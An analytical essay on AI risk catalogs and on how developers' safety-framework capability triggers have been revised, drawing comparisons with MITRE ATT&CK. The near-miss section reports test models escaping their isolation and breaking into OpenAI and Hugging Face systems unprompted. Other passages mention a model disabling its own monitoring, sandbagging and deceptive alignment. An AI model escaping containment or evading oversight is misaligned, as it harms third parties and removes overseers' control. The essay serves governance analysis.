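They acknowledge that an ATT&CK-style catalog covers only deliberate attacks, so it would miss accidents and broad social effects such as mass unemployment. It could become too long for senior managers to use, since ATT&CK and ATLAS don't rank their techniques. It also needs a guide to which defenses stop which attacks. In a 2020 survey they cite, only 57% of respondents found ATT&CK helpful for identifying gaps in their security tools.

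Publishing a catalog is harder, because a detailed list could teach people how to do harm. Ee and colleagues suggest limiting access, perhaps to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But a private catalog would lose most outside contributors, and outsiders couldn't check how out of date it was. Its owners could publish the names, numbers and dates of entries and keep dangerous details private, although for some weapons even a technique's name might reveal too much.

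The proposal was also untested. Ee and colleagues advised developers to start instead with a checklist of safety activities based on NIST guidance, because it was closer to ready. When they looked for gaps in the safety commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023, they left out the ATT&CK-style approach for lack of material.

ATLAS, a partial catalog of attacks on models, has more than tripled its number of techniques since 2021. For attacks that use models, Anthropic sorted real misuse into ATT&CK's categories in a 2026 study, but the study covered only hacking.

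Other researchers have built classifications from incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes one from 2025 by Li and colleagues, based on 499 public reports of generative AI failures. In a 2024 MITRE report, Stanley and Lettie used 135 chatbot incidents and linked the risks to measures that could reduce them, which addresses one of the limits that Ee and colleagues describe. Like ATT&CK, both classifications start from real events, but they can include only what somebody reported.

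A more basic objection to such lists is that they focus on the technology. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) criticizes risk assessments with this focus for overlooking harm that arises from how AI systems, people and institutions interact. Even a complete catalog of techniques would have this weakness. The study suggests news coverage as one source of the missing social context, but it also examines how coverage varies between countries and political leanings. A catalog based on one country's press could therefore miss risks that another country's press covers.

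### What AI risk catalogs can copy

Stable numbering is the easiest part of ATT&CK to copy, but the MIT repository's numbering is inconsistent. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* numbers fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, while the March 2026 version of the repository's paper reverses them. Anyone combining data from the two by number could mistake fraud for weapons. The AI Incident Database has a better system. When its editors merge duplicate incidents, the retired number redirects to the record that replaced it.

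Dated versions also suit AI catalogs, which may be able to use them better than ATT&CK does. The MIT team plans to have a language model reclassify the whole AI Incident Database under the team's revised instructions. If a catalog keeps the original reports, its editors can sort old incidents into new categories and avoid a break like the one that renumbering caused in ATT&CK version 19. But a different model might sort the same reports differently, so editors would need to record the model and instructions used for each version.

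Every risk in the MIT database has a source, and many records include a quotation. The source shows that an author wrote about the risk, whereas the references in an ATT&CK entry usually show that an attacker used the technique. The AI Incident Database falls between the two, because its reports describe particular events but its editors don't independently verify every claim.

MIT and the AI Incident Database accept public suggestions, and the OECD is developing a way to submit incidents. Submissions still need checking, and MIT's experience in 2025 shows that more suggestions don't necessarily lead to more additions.

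### Where AI may be different

ATT&CK draws on reports from many competing security firms, whereas much of the evidence about AI is held by a few developers, who can see how people use their models and how the models behave in private tests.

This difference is smaller for harm that the public can see. The AI Incident Database had about four reports per incident in 2024, though several news articles may repeat one original account. Journalists also often can't find out which model was involved. New laws may bring more evidence from companies, but according to TIME, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require them to report only the most serious incidents.

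MITRE also benefits from small, frequent incidents, because it can often learn about a technique from minor break-ins before someone uses it in a disaster. AI-assisted scams and driving errors are common enough to learn from too, but an AI-designed pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control might have no minor version to study first.

Catalogs can list such risks before they happen if they label the evidence for each one, as ATLAS does with its maturity levels. Similar labels would help preserve warnings that an incident database tends to exclude. For example, if an AI model tried to turn off its own monitoring during a company's test and a safeguard stopped it, the AI Incident Database could at most record the attempt as an issue rather than an incident.

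Labels show how good the evidence is but not how likely or severe the harm would be, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository includes neither. For the worst risks, the first real case might be the catastrophe itself, so a useful scale would need finer steps before that point, such as whether a model can help with one part of building a weapon or with the whole process. AI developers' capability triggers rely on similar distinctions.

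Some risks don't fit the scale. Without an agreed test for suffering, nobody can demonstrate that an AI system suffers. If people gradually hand over decisions to AI, there may be no event that marks when they lost control.

ATT&CK also goes out of date slowly because attackers keep their habits. AI products change faster. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. A developer can also fix a fault for all its users at once, while nobody can make every attacker give up a method that works. A catalog of product faults could therefore fill up with entries that no longer apply. The share of incidents due to unreliable AI has fallen, which is consistent with faults being fixed, although other kinds of incident may have grown faster.

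Much of the harm from AI comes from people misusing it, and the share of reported incidents that were deliberate has been rising. Fraudsters may change tools often but still impersonate a relative or an employer because it works. A catalog of misuse could age as slowly as ATT&CK if its entries described what people do and named specific tools only in the examples.

AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, which Ee and colleagues include among possible adversaries, would be harder to catalog. Millions of copies of such a system might share the same habits, which would make those habits easier to recognize than those of separate human groups. But retraining could change all the copies at once, and there is no long record of such systems from which to judge how quickly a list of their methods would become outdated.

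## Revising the capability triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in a test led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks on both.

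The promised response was stronger safeguards, which at the Critical level must apply during development as well as after release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of them, monitoring software that checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying, and the checks add about 20% to the computing the model needs.

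*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published frameworks. Each framework is in effect a small catalog, with numbered versions and a handful of entries describing what a model might one day do.

### Fifteen versions in under three years

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published 15 versions of their frameworks between September 2023 and July 2026. The last column in the tables below is a judgment based on each developer's explanation. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "AI research" refers to models that automate or greatly speed up AI development.

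| OpenAI version | Change to the triggers | Reason given | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, December 2023 | Began with hacking, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy | – | First version |
| 2, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion; replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement; kept only the biological and chemical part of CBRN | Sharper focus on the risks that matter most | Change of policy |
| Rewrite, announced August 2026 | Still in progress in late September | The old framework no longer fits current systems | An incident and test results |

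OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) calls the three surviving domains Tracked Categories. According to The Decoder, a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and for model behavior. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the company was downgrading key risks.

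| Anthropic version | Change to the triggers | Reason given | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Began with weapons misuse and self-replicating AI | – | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added AI research; self-replication now led only to more testing | Self-replication at that level didn't justify stronger safeguards | A year's experience |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added help for state weapons programs; split AI research into two levels | To clarify what needs more than existing safeguards | Clarification |
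| 2.2, May 2025 | None, but narrowed a security standard | The threats in question didn't call for protection against insiders | Change of policy |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Gave misaligned AI its own trigger; weakened the promised response | One developer can't make the industry safe | Change of policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded AI research | Readers could take it two ways | Readers' comments |
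| 3.2, April 2026 | None, but changed outside review | None | Change of policy |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined help with novel weapons | To match the threat better | Reassessment |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefined AI research | The old wording didn't settle a hard case | Internal discussion |

The entries for versions 2.0 to 3.4 come mainly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 2.1 referred to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the weapons triggers in version 3.4 cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the changelog gives no reason for the change.

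| Google DeepMind version | Change to the triggers | Reason given | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Began with autonomy, biosecurity, hacking and AI research | – | First version |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Added deceptive alignment (a model hiding aims its developers don't share); dropped autonomy; widened biosecurity to CBRN | Lessons from using version 1.0 and from outside experts | Research |
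| 3.0, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; sharpened definitions | To keep the strictest measures for the gravest threats | Research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Merged misalignment with AI research; added a second kind of level, "tracked" | A short note, with no press release | Change of policy |

Developers did not cite an incident as the reason for any of the 12 revisions. OpenAI's rewrite will be the first revision for which a developer has done so. At most five of the 12 added a whole domain, and those additions mostly drew on existing ideas. Google's framework covered AI research from its first version, five months before Anthropic added it. OpenAI listed persuasion in 2023, and Google followed with harmful manipulation 21 months later.

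Google's trigger, as AINews describes it, covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. This is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from its list five months earlier. Two well-informed companies looked at much the same evidence and made opposite changes, so a change in one of these lists is weak evidence that the danger has changed.

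A developer can have defenses against a risk even if its policy has no trigger for it. Anthropic's policy has no trigger for hacking, though the company's models are among the best at it, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports hacking tests and describes safeguards against misuse. A trigger adds a commitment made in advance, which outsiders can compare with what the company does.

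### Rules for revising the lists

OpenAI and Google have each promised to review their frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic's policy sets no interval for reviewing the triggers, but requires a Risk Report every three to six months on threats, test results and safeguards. It also requires a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic decides a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly.

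Outside rules set similar intervals. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, has signatories assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think one is no longer adequate. All three companies have signed it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a yearly review.

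These duties only require a developer to review its list of capability triggers, so it could meet every deadline without changing the list. A developer that overlooked a danger one year could easily overlook it again the next.

The law can still affect which risks developers' frameworks cover. The EU Code names four that every signatory must assess: CBRN, hacking, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Manipulation returned in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says this document shows how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the worst risks.

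#### Clauses for risks on no list

The Code also requires signatories to search for large-scale risks besides the four it names, such as risks to public health or to society as a whole, that their models could pose, and to decide which ones to assess further.

OpenAI has Research Categories for dangers that it doesn't yet understand or can't measure well enough to track. These include models that copy themselves, models that deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging) and models that get around their safeguards. OpenAI is developing ways to assess these dangers, but a Research Category has no threshold that would trigger a promised response.

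Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report how it chose which threats to assess. It goes further for misalignment. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight claims in the argument that the risk is low, meaning that the list of ways things could go wrong is complete enough. MITRE makes no such claim for ATT&CK. Putting the claim in writing lets reviewers challenge it directly, but it is hard to support because a threat that nobody thought of leaves no evidence in the analysis.

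### A yearly review and a 3.6-month doubling

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If the trend holds, the length grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6).

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in task length |
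|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 16 months | 4.4 | 22-fold |

The last row is included because OpenAI took about 16 months to replace the beta version of its safety framework, and another 16 to announce that it was rewriting version 2.

Suppose a developer expects a particular danger once models can do 40-hour tasks, and its best model can now do 10-hour tasks. Reaching 40 hours would take two doublings, or 7.2 months. A review after six months would find the best model at about 32 hours, leaving a little over a month to prepare. A review after a year would come nearly five months too late, when the best model could do tasks of about 100 hours.

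This arithmetic requires knowing where the danger starts, and developers often don't know. Anthropic's first policy required a fixed safety margin between a model's capabilities and a trigger. The company dropped the margin in its second policy because it decided that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large it should be.

A tenfold increase in task length may add no new kinds of risk. It may only carry a model past triggers that already exist, as happened with Astra. MIT's repository added more than 600 published risks in 2025 but only one new category. New kinds of risk can also appear while task length stays the same. Prompt injection became a serious problem when companies connected models to their email and files, which has little to do with how long a model can work unaided. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so the trend in task length is poor evidence about a model's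 ability to help with a biological weapon.

The doubling time is therefore a good reason to test models against existing triggers every few months, but a much weaker reason to rewrite the list of triggers that often. Anthropic's approach of issuing frequent Risk Reports and changing its policy as needed fits this reasonably well.

Speed may deserve its own entry, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which Anthropic acknowledges that rules for releasing dangerous models may need a companion policy on the pace of research. If the next model arrives before anyone has finished making the last one safe, a trigger for each model can't solve that problem.

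### Writing a trigger before the harm

The main objection to using ATT&CK as a model for safety frameworks is that MITRE adds a technique only after attackers have used it, often more than a year later. A framework that worked the same way would add a trigger for engineered pandemics only after one had occurred.

Developers have avoided this by writing entries for things that haven't happened. For three triggers that models have since reached, or that a developer has treated as reached, the lag was negative:

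| Trigger | First written | Reached | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | September 2023 | May 2025, as a precaution | 20 months |
| OpenAI: Critical hacking ability | December 2023 | September 2026 | 32 months |
| Anthropic: AI research | October 2024 | November 2026 | 25 months |

These leads are encouraging, but they have the same bias as lags measured only for techniques that MITRE eventually listed, because a danger that no developer foresaw can't appear in the table. The developers also reworded all three triggers before a model reached them, so the versions reached were newer than the leads suggest.

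Long notice doesn't guarantee that a developer's response will be ready. OpenAI had 32 months' notice of the Critical level, but according to Constantin, it still had to pause about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold.

Hypothetical entries can also be wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had set, wasn't dangerous enough to justify them. It admitted that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were. Early warning seems worth such mistakes, but developers who have to withdraw several triggers may find it harder to get anyone to take the rest seriously.

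#### Near misses

In some fields, people learn about disasters from near misses, and AI now has a good example. In 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

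OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names this incident and the early evidence about Astra as two developments that underlined the growing risk. So a near miss did lead a developer to reconsider its list, although hacking was already on it. The incident exposed a missing safeguard. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

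Because capability triggers start safeguards only when a model reaches a certain level, a developer that misjudges the level will leave the safeguards off when it needs them. Near misses also don't help with dangers that may have no minor version, such as an engineered pandemic.

#### Capability tests

The strongest reply to the objection is that laboratory tests can reveal a model's dangers before anyone is harmed, as Astra's hacking tests did before its release. Tests are less reliable when the capability is hard to define, as with Anthropic's trigger for AI research.

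Under version 3.4, a model meets this trigger if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also count the trigger as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the speedup seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

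*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic approached this threshold. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. On November 10, Anthropic declared in documents for its planned share sale that the trigger had been met, based on what it expected from future models.

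In the same documents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Much of the evidence consists of what the company calls "lagging indicators," such as test scores that show faster progress only after the research behind them is over. The trigger could easily have described something that had already happened, as an ATT&CK entry does, but the clause that lets Anthropic act on expectations prevented this.

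Outsiders can check a measurement, at least in principle, but Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for readers to judge the decision. The filing also doesn't give the expected acceleration or identify the future models.

Tests also tend to cover only what somebody thought to test. InfoQ mentions that OpenAI's report on Astra found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. This decline makes other dangers harder to notice, but it isn't a dangerous capability itself and isn't among OpenAI's Tracked Categories.

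#### Shorter reviews and catch-all clauses

More frequent reviews help only if there is something new to review, and they can lower the quality of the work. Anthropic originally planned to test its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late, and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. According to its changelog, the shorter interval had also pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. Reviews triggered by an event, such as the 30-day analysis for a riskier internal model, avoid some of this problem.

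The one informative test of catch-all clauses has been OpenAI's Research Categories. More than a year before OpenAI's own models broke out of their test environment, the categories already included models that get around safeguards. The clause covered roughly the right danger, but nobody had turned it into a trigger, and OpenAI still left the monitoring off. A catch-all clause would be more useful if it came with a default response, such as running basic monitoring on every new model until tests show that the model doesn't need it.

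Anthropic and OpenAI are moving from lists of required safeguards toward written arguments that a system is safe. Anthropic's policy now calls for such arguments because lists of specific controls proved too rigid. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes them for training too, and calls them "an aspirational north star". This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a danger can be in scope even if it isn't on a list, though whoever writes the argument still has to think of it.

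### Revisions that weaken the list

An easily revised list is riskier in AI safety than in computer security. An AI developer decides whether to keep its own capability triggers, and it can lose months of sales if a model reaches one, whereas MITRE loses nothing by keeping an entry in ATT&CK.

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety policy, narrowing its standard for protecting models from theft. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it put the standard into force for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

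Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a trick to defeat the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal a model in any case. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who leaked a model could give everyone a copy without safeguards. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the company had changed its mind about the threat or had found the old standard too difficult to meet.

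The larger retreat came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a similar public commitment. Version 3.0 divided the safeguards into measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

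Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company conceded that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Whether the change was wise depends mostly on how competitors respond to a unilateral promise. Dropping the promise makes everyone less safe if it puts pressure on competitors to match it, but keeping it could give them the lead if they ignore it.

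Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong case that they are safe, or if all its serious competitors have better protections. But it must first be confident about what other companies are doing, and it warns that it often won't be.

The change from the old promise to the new one had a practical effect within nine months, when Anthropic declared its AI research trigger met. The policy in force at that point no longer committed Anthropic to halt until adequate safeguards were in place. It called for ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development and closer study of the models' behavior, and it required an outside review of any Risk Report with major redactions.

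Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows a similar retreat. AINews reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under version 2, it can release a model with "high" capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Some experts praised the clearer categories, and others were worried.

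A good public record makes such changes easier to see. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most new versions and explains most of its changes, while thezvi warns that OpenAI's list of changes in version 2 is incomplete. SB 53's rule on justifications will help with future revisions, but a developer can still give a clear explanation for a bad change. Anthropic needs only its board's approval for a new version, after consulting a trust that oversees the company. The new version can take effect on the day it is published, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

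Developers could reduce the problem by adding triggers immediately but removing or loosening them only after a notice period and an outside review. Anthropic has a mild version of this rule for its safety goals, but not for its triggers. It says it will try not to make the goals easier just because it has failed to meet them.

Laws could go further by taking the decision away from the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with required risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei runs Anthropic, and rules that bind every developer would remove the company's stated reason for weakening its own promises. Lawmakers would also have to update their list, which usually takes them longer than 3.6 months.
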